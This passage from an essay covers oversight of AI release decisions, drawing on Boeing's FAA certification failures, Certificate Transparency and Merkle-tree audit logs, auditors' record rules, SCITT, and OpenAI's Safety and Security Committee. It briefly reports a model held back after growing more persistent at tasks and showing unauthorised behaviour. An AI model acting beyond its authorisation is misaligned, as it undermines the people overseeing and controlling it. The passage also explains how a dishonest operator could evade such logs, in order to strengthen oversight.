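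The law did not change who pays unit members. In 2021, the FAA questioned a small sample of them at Boeing, and 35% reported problems such as pressure or obstacles to being open with the agency. Boeing separated the unit's administration from its design engineers that year, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members.

### The 2024 expert panel and what followed

The reform law also required the panel whose report the FAA published in 2024. Its members studied more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and conducted more than 250 interviews. They concluded that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them. Managers could still punish a unit member through salary decisions or the rankings that determine who gets furloughed first.

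The panel also learned that managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline might be asked to investigate safety concerns. Executives had only a weak financial incentive to act on such concerns, because product safety accounted for about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022. Experienced engineers were leaving, so the remaining experts had less time to train others. Some unit members outside Washington state felt isolated.

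The panel's own access was limited. Two Boeing contacts handled all its requests. Boeing marked its documents as proprietary, and the confidentiality agreements barred panel members from publishing proprietary information or using assistants to go through the documents. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. None of this proves that Boeing hid anything, but a company that controls the requests and prepares the witnesses can influence even a large investigation. The number and length of the interviews make the findings more credible, since Boeing could hardly have coached so many people to tell the same story.

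By September 2024, the FAA had agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, according to FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). After the door plug accident, the agency had also audited Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, alleged 97 instances of noncompliance, and limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month.

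The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 2025. That September, it allowed Boeing to resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft, which FAA inspectors had been issuing. The same month, it proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one, a Boeing employee outside the certification unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the unit member had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

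That incident happened almost two years after the FAA began approving new unit members. The law had evidently not stopped the pressure, but the FAA found out about it and could act. A fine of this size is unlikely to worry Boeing much. Personal fines from the FAA, which the law allows, might matter more to the supervisors.

### Do closely watched chief executives tell their boards less?

*A Theory of Friendly Boards*, by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira (The Journal of Finance, 2007), makes a serious argument against tougher boards. In its model, the board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the directors also become better able to overrule him. The more closely they monitor him, the more he risks by talking. Shareholders may do better with a fairly friendly board, because directors can't advise or monitor a chief executive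 who tells them nothing.

The model assumes that the board depends on the chief executive for its information. A much simpler calculation gives an idea of how a second source changes his incentives. Let *A* be the value to him of the board's advice, *L* his loss if the directors overrule him, *m* the chance that they will do so once they know the facts, and *q* the chance that they will learn the facts without him. If he tells them, he can expect *A* − *mL*. If he keeps quiet, he can expect −*qmL*. He therefore gains by telling them when

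*A* > (1 − *q*)*mL*.

Suppose *A* is 2 and *L* is 10. With no second source, he will talk only if the chance of being overruled is below 20%. If the directors have a 50% chance of finding out anyway, he will talk if the chance of being overruled is below 40%. If they have an 80% chance of finding out, he gains by talking unless they are certain to overrule him. The directors can monitor him more closely without losing his cooperation, and if they punish concealment, he has another reason to talk.

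This works only if the second source is independent and has the relevant information. A chief executive who controls the testers' pay, or who discourages them from writing things down, can reduce *q*. Nobody on the review staff can tell the board about a merger that the chief executive is considering privately, so the original argument still largely applies to business strategy. It is weaker for safety approvals, because the reviewers usually know the test results before the chief executive does.

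Boeing's experience also suggests that a friendly board may not hear much about safety. According to Zurn's 2021 account, the directors hardly monitored Muilenburg on safety, yet he told them little about it. Perhaps he did not think he needed their advice on flight-control software. If *A* is close to zero, even a small chance of interference is enough to keep a chief executive quiet.

### Lawsuits and candour

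A lawyer might advise directors not to collect detailed safety records, since those records may later be used in court. Under Delaware law, shareholders can inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. They need some credible evidence of wrongdoing, but not proof. Boeing's shareholders used this right before both lawsuits. In the second, they filled 95 pages of their complaint with material from routine reports to the board and its committees, according to Zurn. Engineers who expect their frank statements to be quoted in a complaint may well write more vaguely.

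Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders can now normally obtain only a defined list of records, including board minutes and the materials directors received in connection with a board decision. They must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. Courts can order further documents in limited cases, but a shareholder who wants emails between employees usually has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those particular emails are essential.

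The narrower law protects most internal correspondence better than before, but board papers remain on the list. A company that wanted to minimise its exposure could therefore keep the full approval record among the staff and send the directors a bland summary. Although the law makes lawsuits harder overall, it makes giving directors direct access to the record legally riskier relative to leaving it with staff.

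However, keeping records from directors protects the company less than it might hope. The 2025 changes limit what shareholders can inspect before a lawsuit, but once a case survives the first attempt to dismiss it, they can demand emails and question witnesses under oath. Prosecutors and congressional investigators have their own powers to obtain records. They exposed most of what Boeing's employees had written about MCAS, and the directors were among the last to know about it.

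The two Boeing rulings should also reassure directors who want to read more safety reports. In 2021, the suit survived largely because the board had received so little information. In 2026, the directors won partly because they had received many reports, and Zurn warned against turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". The two accidents differed greatly, so the reports alone may not explain the different results. The directors also waited 18 months for the dismissal after the shareholders filed their second complaint in February 2025, and a separate federal suit over Boeing's public statements about safety was still pending when it came.

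Reviewers' fear of writing frankly is harder to remove than directors' fear of reading what they write. In Washington state, Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA jointly run a programme that encourages employees to report safety problems by keeping their reports confidential and protecting them from punishment. The 2024 panel noted that similar programmes had produced useful information at other companies, and recommended extending this one to all Boeing sites.

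An AI company could make the same promise to its review staff, and could ask each reviewer for a short signed opinion with the evidence and any objection. Facts and reasons are less embarrassing in court than sarcastic messages between colleagues, and more useful to a director. If directors hear another serious objection while questioning reviewers in person, they should make sure it goes into the record. Otherwise the company would be protecting itself from lawsuits by leaving the next overseer without a record of the objection.

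## Certificate Transparency: a public log that shows when it has been altered

A later overseer can't use a reviewer's written objection if someone has deleted it. A company's own managers and system administrators can rewrite its files most easily, and a careful one can do so without leaving a trace. Certificate Transparency, which dates from 2013, deals with a similar problem on the web. It uses public, tamper-evident logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A log's operator can still change an old entry, but anyone who kept a short code from an earlier visit can detect the change.

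### The break-in at DigiNotar

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to that web address. Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and before Certificate Transparency, almost any of them could issue a certificate for any address, and the address's owner might never find out.

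An intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in June 2011 and issued at least 531 false certificates, as Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues recount in *Black Tulip* (2012), a report by the security company Fox-IT. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the damage, but it had missed a certificate for google.com. Attackers used that certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran, before somebody posted it online on 28 August.

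The investigators never established how many certificates the intruder had issued. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that issued the certificates, and the intruder had full control of all eight servers and had deleted or altered some of their records. A suspicious log entry was therefore weak evidence of what had happened, and a lack of suspicious entries was no evidence that nothing had. Fox-IT also found serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records, so the intruder may have issued other false certificates that nobody has identified. No one could reliably tell the genuine certificates from the false ones, so even the genuine ones became worthless. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

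An AI company that keeps its approval records only on servers its own administrators control has the same weakness, even without an intruder. If a record contains no dissent, an overseer can't tell whether everyone agreed or someone removed an objection.

### Symantec's test certificates

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe the remedy in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. A certificate authority submits each certificate to one or more public logs, often just before issuing it. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp as evidence of the submission. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). The owner of a web address can watch the logs for certificates that nobody asked for. An authority can still issue a false certificate,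 but the logs make it much harder to do so unnoticed.

On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority belonging to Symantec issued an unauthorised pre-certificate for google.com. A pre-certificate is the version submitted to the logs before the final certificate. Google found it in the logs and announced the discovery four days later in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015). Symantec explained that the pre-certificate had come from an internal test. It was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to think anyone had used it against the public.

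Symantec then investigated itself and reported 23 test certificates issued without the owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for real addresses and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had ever registered. Its first report had covered less than 1% of at least 2,645 certificates.

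Symantec may well have believed its first count. Sleevi complained that the company could not work out the extent of the problem even after an audit, but did not accuse it of hiding anything. Google could check the count because it had a source that Symantec did not control.

That source was incomplete because Chrome then required logging only for a premium type of certificate, so many of Symantec's test certificates would not have been in the logs. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward. It also wanted an outside auditor to check that Symantec's internal audit logs were reasonably safe from tampering.

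Someone also has to read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that Cloudflare runs. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare operates such logs and alerts its customers to suspicious entries. Yet it learned of them only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued, from outsiders' reports. It misjudged two of the reports before acting on a third. Cloudflare said that its alerts did not work for numerical addresses, that its staff could not keep up with the number of certificates, and that it had not switched on alerts for all its own addresses because they produced so much noise.

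### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The most common method, SHA-256, turns any file, from a single word to the weights of a large model, into a code of 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing the contents and checking whether the hashes match.

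The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each hash covers the new entry together with the previous hash. If the entries are *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then

*c*₁ = *H*(*d*₁) and *c*ₖ = *H*(*c*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *d*ₖ).

An overseer who writes down *c*₈ can check whether any of the eight entries has since been changed. If someone rewrites entry 3, *c*₃ changes, and so does every hash after it. An administrator could recalculate the whole chain to make it consistent, but the last hash would no longer match the overseer's copy. A chain kept only on the company's own servers lacks this protection, because whoever changes an entry can also recalculate the hashes after it.

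Chains are slow to check. To confirm that entry 3 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the overseer would have to work through almost all of the later ones.

### A Merkle tree with eight entries

Certificate Transparency uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results two at a time until one hash is left at the top. In the diagram, H3 is the hash of entry 3, and H1-4 covers entries 1 to 4.

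```
                     H1-8
               /              \
           H1-4                H5-8
          /    \              /    \
      H1-2      H3-4      H5-6      H7-8
      /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
     H1  H2    H3  H4    H5  H6    H7  H8
```

Suppose an overseer holds the top hash and wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log. The operator sends the entry and three hashes: H4, H1-2 and H5-8. The overseer then does four calculations:

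1. Hash entry 3 to get H3.
2. Join H3 and H4, and hash them to get H3-4.
3. Join H1-2 and H3-4, and hash them to get H1-4.
4. Join H1-4 and H5-8, and hash them to get the top hash.

If the result matches the top hash the overseer already holds, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the operator sent it. This is called an inclusion proof. The overseer does not need to see the other seven entries, which helps if they are confidential. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a log of a billion needs about 30.

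A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the overseer saved the top hash when the log had six entries. Call it *R*₆, and call the new top hash *R*₈. The operator sends H1-4, H5-6 and H7-8, and the overseer checks two equations:

*R*₆ = *H*(H1-4 ‖ H5-6)

*R*₈ = *H*(H1-4 ‖ *H*(H5-6 ‖ H7-8))

If both hold, the first six entries are the same as before. If the operator had changed entry 2, H1-4 would have changed too, and no single value would satisfy both equations, because the first requires the old value and the second requires the new one. Laurie and colleagues give a limit on the length of these proofs, which comes to 21 hashes for a million entries.

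The operator also signs each top hash, along with the number of entries and the time. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The operator therefore cannot disown a top hash it has signed.

### Independent witnesses

A dishonest operator can evade these checks by keeping two logs. Suppose an AI company's log contains a reviewer's objection to a release. The operator builds a second log without the objection, then shows the complete log to the board and the shortened one to the regulator. Each log is consistent with its own past, so the board and the regulator could check their proofs for years and find nothing wrong. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave the remedy to others.

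The board and the regulator could discover the deception by comparing their top hashes, which would differ for the same number of entries. Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness is an outside organisation that runs a small program, which stores the latest top hash it has received from each log. When an operator submits a new top hash, the program checks a consistency proof from the old one and adds its own signature only if the proof is valid. Readers accept a top hash only if enough witnesses have signed it.

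If there are *N* witnesses and readers require *q* signatures, two conflicting versions need 2*q* signatures in total, so at least 2*q* − *N* witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. With three witnesses and two required signatures, the operator needs only one dishonest witness to get both versions signed. With five witnesses and four required signatures, it needs three, but the log is held up whenever any two witnesses are offline at the same time.

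In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes building a small public directory of encryption keys along these lines. The log, the privacy protections and the witnesses took fewer than 500 lines of code, and waiting for the witnesses' signatures added less than a second. Readers require signatures from two of three witnesses, one of which Valsorda's own organisation runs. By the arithmetic above, that organisation could in principle deceive readers without outside help. This hardly matters in a demonstration, but an AI company's overseers should not count a witness that the company runs. Valsorda also had to prevent a simpler deception, in which the operator hides new entries by sending readers an old top hash. The witnesses date their signatures, so a reader can reject a top hash that is too old.

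Public witness services are still new. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians were running 15 small witness devices. One Google team, TrustFabric, backed all of them, and the post calls for more independent organisations to take part. The team is still preparing its newer witness for everyday use, according to Transparency.dev. An AI company could instead ask its regulator, its auditor and a university to act as witnesses. They would not need clearance to read secrets, because a witness handles only hashes and never judges whether an entry is true.

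### An entry for an AI approval

A log entry for an approval could be short, because the bulky and confidential material can stay in the evidence file. The entry below is invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 7 |
| Model | Model X, build 14, with hashes of its weights and safety filters |
| Decision | Release to 200 trusted customers |
| Evidence | Salted hash of the file containing the test results and safeguards report |
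| Votes | Reviewers A and B in favour, reviewer C against |
| Conditions | Monitoring must work by 1 March, or the approval lapses |
| Signatures | Reviewers A, B and C, and the executive who decided |
| Time | 3 February, 16:40 UTC |

The hash of the weights prevents confusion between versions that share a name. It may be too strict, because engineers often compress a model to run it more cheaply, and the compressed copy has a different hash. The company would have to log each variant or state in advance which changes need no new approval. The filters need their own hash, since a company can make a product much more dangerous by weakening them without changing the weights.

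Each reviewer should sign with a private key that nobody else at the company can use. Otherwise the chair could record an objection as a vote in favour, and the log would preserve the false vote. If a reviewer changes their mind, they add a new entry that refers to the original entry, which stays unchanged.

Nobody can remove an entry without being detected, so the company should not log sensitive details such as a recipe for a weapon or a reviewer's medical leave. Valsorda keeps unwanted text out of his log by entering only hashes of what users submit, and an AI company could do the same with reviewers' comments.

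A company with a few dozen approvals a year hardly needs a Merkle tree. It could email each signed approval the same day to its directors and regulator, who would then hold copies that nobody at the company could alter. The tree becomes worthwhile if the company also logs every test run and deployment, which could add up to millions of entries, or if outsiders should be able to check one entry without seeing the rest.

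### Checking a confidential file later

A regulator may have no right to read an evidence file on the day of a release, or may not want the job of protecting it. A salted hash lets the regulator hold a check on the file without holding the file:

1. The company generates a salt, a random string of 32 bytes.
2. It joins the salt to the evidence file, hashes the two together and sends the hash to the regulator.
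3. It keeps the salt and the file.
4. If the regulator later has reason to inspect the file, the company hands over both, and the regulator recalculates the hash.

If the hashes match, the regulator has the same file that existed on the day of the release, so the company cannot have edited it to look better after a later accident.

The salt protects files with guessable contents. If a file contains only the votes of three reviewers, each of whom could approve, object or abstain, there are 27 possible files, and anyone who saw an unsalted hash could try them all in an instant. A salt of 32 random bytes makes the number of combinations too large for anyone to try.

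Anthropic has used this kind of commitment for security research. When it announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, it published hashes of the details of many unpatched software vulnerabilities and promised to reveal the details once the vulnerabilities were patched. Readers could then confirm that Anthropic had known the details when it published the hashes, and attackers learned very little in the meantime.

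The company can also let the regulator check part of a file. If the file has eight sections, the company can give each section its own salt, arrange the sections in a Merkle tree and send the regulator the top hash. To show the regulator the section on safeguards, it hands over that section, its salt and three hashes from the tree. The regulator can then check that the company has not altered the section since sending the top hash, without seeing a section on how to make a biological weapon.

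A dishonest company could cheat in two obvious ways. It could seal both a worrying report and a reassuring one, then open whichever suits it later. The remedy is to allow only one evidence hash per decision and to question any extra hash. The company could also say it lost the file or the salt. Valsorda points out that anyone monitoring a log can't tell lost data from a refusal to hand it over. A regulator would therefore need a rule that counts a missing file as a breach, whatever the reason.

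### False entries, missing entries and unread evidence

A tamper-evident log proves that an entry existed by a certain time and has not changed since, which is enough to stop backdating. A company that launches a model on Monday and approves it on Wednesday cannot obtain witnesses' signatures from Monday. But the log would look the same if a committee approved the launch orally on Monday and wrote the entry on Wednesday.

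An entry can also be false from the start. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a recent internet standard for logs of this kind by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, states that registering a statement proves only who produced it. If JPMorgan had logged its value-at-risk spreadsheet in 2012, the log would have preserved the faulty formula and helped later investigators date the error, but it would not have warned anyone at the time.

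Missing entries are a more serious problem. Birkholz and colleagues note that an organisation can refuse to register some or all of its statements, and cryptography would not have put Microsoft's India test into OpenAI's records. Web browsers address this by rejecting unlogged certificates, so an authority that skips the logs issues certificates that don't work. Where no such check exists, detection depends on luck. Most programs that use Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 service do not require logging, and Cloudflare says it was fortunate that Fina had logged its certificates anyway.

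An AI company could build a similar check into the software that runs its models, so that the software loads a set of weights only if the log contains a valid approval for them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute system, launched in 2024, already does something like this for a different purpose. An iPhone sends AI requests to a server only after verifying that the server runs software listed in a public log.

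The check would still be weaker than the one on the web. Browser makers are mostly independent of the certificate authorities they oversee, whereas an AI company controls its own servers and could switch the check off. A partner with its own copy of the weights would also need to run the check. Overseers would still have to match approvals to deployments, but they would have far fewer discrepancies to explain if the software blocked most unapproved launches.

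A signature also doesn't show that the signer read the evidence. The company's document system could record when each reviewer opened the file. If an executive signs off on a 300-page report four minutes after opening it, a director has good reason to be concerned. But a reviewer who left the file open all afternoon may or may not have read it, and a director would have to ask the reviewer what was in it to find out.

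### Audit trails and auditors' working papers

Regulators had rules to protect records from tampering long before they could use Merkle trees. The FDA's rule on electronic records, usually called Part 11, dates from 1997. Companies covered by it must keep a secure audit trail that automatically records the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier version, and FDA inspectors can review and copy the trail. A signed record must show the signer's name, when they signed and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

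That last requirement would be worth copying at AI companies, because an executive's signature could mean "I have read the evidence and accept the risk" or only "I have seen the group's recommendation".

Under Part 11, the company runs the system that produces the audit trail, so an administrator with enough privileges may be able to edit both the record and the trail. DigiNotar's case illustrates this weakness. The FDA has to rely on inspections and the threat of penalties. In 2003 guidance, the agency said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, though its other record-keeping rules still applied.

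US auditors work under a stricter rule about deletion. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after staff at the audit firm Arthur Andersen had shredded documents about their client Enron. The board's documentation standard originally gave auditors 45 days after releasing a report to assemble a complete file of their working papers, and in 2024 the board adopted a reduction to 14 days. After the deadline, auditors may not delete anything from the file, and if they add material they must record who added it, when and why. They must keep the file for seven years.

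The standard also requires the file to be clear enough that an experienced auditor with no connection to the job can understand the work from it. If members of the audit team disagreed about the final conclusion on a significant matter, the file must record the disagreement. OpenAI's framework has no such requirement for its Safety Advisory Group, and an AI regulator could adopt the audit standard's wording almost unchanged.

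Auditors have broken the rule anyway. In 2016 the board fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million, partly because its staff had altered working papers and misled inspectors. If the firm had lodged a hash of the finished file with the board at the deadline, inspectors could have detected any later alteration in seconds. But they would also have needed an audit trail to see which page had changed and who had changed it, and a retention rule to forbid the firm from throwing the file away. The three protections work best together. For an AI release, the deadline should also come before the launch, while the evidence can still affect the decision.

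### SCITT and other proposals for AI developers

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is the closest thing to a ready-made approval log. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published its architecture, by Birkholz and colleagues, in June 2026. The architecture extends the idea behind Certificate Transparency to any signed statement about a product, with a focus on software.

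An organisation signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, adds the statement to a tamper-evident log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof, so anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt offline. The standard's example receipt, for the eighth entry in a log of eight, contains three hashes.

Birkholz and colleagues list release approvals among the statements a company might register, along with security test results and records of deployment. They do not define what an approval should contain, so the log would accept "Model X approved" as well as a full entry with votes and conditions.

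The service's operator can set stricter rules, which the standard calls a registration policy. A regulator could require a policy that rejects any approval with fewer than three reviewers' signatures, or without a hash of the evidence file. The operator has to register the policy in the log, so it cannot secretly relax the rules before a difficult release and tighten them afterwards.

The standard also lets different organisations make conflicting statements about the same product. An outside evaluator could register an objection to a model under the same identifier as the company's approval. The company could not delete the objection, though it might try to persuade the operator not to accept statements from evaluators.

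Even a log that contains only hashes can reveal when a company built and signed things, and a competitor might work out from this that a release was near. An AI company would probably prefer a log that only its overseers can read, with public witnesses who see only the top hash. The standard allows a service to store hashes instead of full statements, but it describes transparency as resting on a publicly available record, so a log closed to the public would lose some of the benefit.

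Parts of the SCITT family are also unfinished. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists a specification, still with the editors, for how programs communicate with a transparency service. It also lists a document on an alternative form of receipt, which the IETF's steering group is due to consider on 17 December 2026.

Other work for AI developers has less to do with approvals. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool that signs AI models and can record the signatures in a public log. Users can check that a model came from its stated publisher and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but not whether anyone judged it safe.

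Stanford Law School's commentary on AI systems that modify themselves comes a little closer by recommending that companies keep unalterable logs of the changes such a system makes and require a human to approve sensitive changes before they take effect. It also warns that a company may switch off these logs to improve performance, and advises directors to ask management whether the logs exist. The controls come from a voluntary framework and are meant mainly for tracing what the system did. They would record that a person approved a change, but the commentary does not call for recording the reviewers' votes or the evidence they saw, or for keeping a copy of the log outside the company.

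An AI developer could start using SCITT for its approvals now, because the basic format is ready and Valsorda's experience suggests that this would take little programming. The developer would first have to agree with its overseers on what each entry should contain, and then give them the top hash after every approval.

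## OpenAI since 2024: a board committee that can delay a release

An approval log is useful only to an overseer who is allowed to read the files behind its entries and can act on what they contain. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to stop a release, but its right to read the files is harder to establish. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, six months after the old board dismissed Sam Altman for not being candid with it.

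### From Altman's colleagues to independent directors

At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, as Carrier Management (2024) reported. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety practices. Its members were Altman, three other directors (Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman) and five senior employees, including the heads of preparedness and security. The committee was badly placed to check Altman's decisions as chief executive because he and five people who worked for him sat on it.

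After the review, the board reorganised the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, announced an independent committee led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman was no longer a member. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

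Several employees on the first committee managed the people who tested models, so they could have known about a disagreement among testers without a briefing. The independent directors now on the committee depend on someone else to tell them.

### The 2025 agreements

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public mission as well as profit. The nonprofit kept control of it. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI negotiated with those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The terms appear in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and, in more detail, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On the committee,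 they provide that:

- it belongs to the nonprofit, not the corporation, and oversees safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of models
- it can require protective measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release
- the corporation must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security
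- its members, and the corporation's directors, may consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide such matters, and not the financial interests of shareholders
- OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to its authority.

A power to halt releases works very differently from a right to approve them when the committee knows little. If the committee can only halt releases, a model goes out unless a member has learned of a reason to stop it, whereas if its approval is required, management has to make a case for the release and cannot release the model until the committee agrees. OpenAI has not published the contract, which presumably specifies which rule applies to an ordinary release.

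The agreements give the chair, Kolter, his own information rights. He may not sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings. He receives everything its directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety. The right is broad, but what he learns depends on what management tells those directors. At Boeing in 2018, a chair with the same right would have received little about the Lion Air crash beyond Dennis Muilenburg's reassuring messages.

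Another clause, which may be more useful, requires the corporation to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge, where the nonprofit needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could perhaps use this clause to borrow an engineer to read approval records for it. But it would need the support of the nonprofit's board, which includes Altman. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, nine of that board's ten directors also sat on the corporation's board at the start of September 2026.

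### What the attorneys general can see

The memorandum mainly gives California's attorney general meetings with OpenAI. Senior people from the corporation must be available every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year, but the memorandum does not require this of the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission".

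The attorney general has much stronger rights over corporate transactions. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice, including all material facts, before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a weakening of its special voting shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can demand more information and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

None of this applies to the release of a model. An official could ask at a quarterly meeting why the committee had allowed a release, but the memorandum gives no clear right to see the approval record. OpenAI agreed to hand over the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, so California should at least know what the committee can block. The attorney general also kept all of the office's existing legal powers.

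Delaware's published terms include advance notice of significant changes in governance. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, planned to monitor OpenAI quarterly alongside California and said she would sue if she had to, according to Delaware Public Media (2025). Quarterly meetings may work well for checking whether the nonprofit still controls the corporation, but OpenAI launches models too often for them to check individual releases.

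### What reaches the committee before a release

On the public evidence, the committee receives briefings and regular reports as a matter of course, and has to ask for anything more.

The fullest account is still the September 2024 announcement, in which OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also get regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring, and have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. It reviewed the launch criteria and safety evaluation results for the o1 model, which OpenAI launched that month. OpenAI did not say whether the committee saw the complete results or a selection.

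The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lets the committee review decisions and require reports from leadership. It does not commit OpenAI to sending the committee the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although any employee can request a summary of that recommendation, with some limits on sensitive information.

| Material | Public commitment to the committee |
|---|---|
| Briefing on safety evaluations | Yes, from company leaders, for major releases |
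| Technical assessments | Regular reports, in unspecified detail |
| Complete evaluation results | Only if the committee requires them from leadership |
| Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | Only if the committee requires it from leadership |
| Individual reviewers' opinions and dissents | None specifically |
| Safety information that the corporation's directors receive | Yes, to the chair |

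The committee may receive more than this in practice. Kolter is an expert who could easily ask for the raw scores, and OpenAI would have trouble explaining a refusal.

The committee's role in setting the rules is also unclear. In 2024 OpenAI said that the committee would approve a new, integrated safety framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, however, the advisory group recommends changes and leadership decides on them. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with new California and EU laws, the company presents material updates to the committee "for oversight". Neither document expressly requires the committee's approval. If management can change the thresholds without that approval, a reported pass is less informative unless the committee also knows whether the test became easier.

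Several documents that could settle these questions remain private, including the nonprofit board's resolution of 15 September 2024, which defines the committee's authority, and the agreement on the staff and resources that the corporation provides. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI has not explained which decisions it counts as concerning "safety and security". The campaign also found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff of its own to help the committee, whose members are all part-time. Testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the corporation as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to play down the committee. But if the nonprofit has nobody to read the records for the directors, the directors will have to rely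 heavily on the corporation's account.

### The delays

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice (Lopatto and Field, 2026). In the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he added that the committee had often asked for more data before its "final review", which had also delayed models. He said that nobody had resisted.

His testimony partly answers an objection from the time of the restructuring. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Two formal delays are such evidence, and the reference to a final review suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before launch. But the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or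 why, so either delay could have been a three-day wait for a missing test or a three-month wait over a serious danger. Kolter also spoke of requests, so it is not clear that the committee has ever had to order a delay against management's wishes. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for things management was willing to give.

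OpenAI itself initiated the best-known delays of 2026. In August it slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 28 September it held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but does not mention the committee. It is encouraging that management listened when researchers objected, though the committee matters most when management does not listen.

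### A break-in during testing

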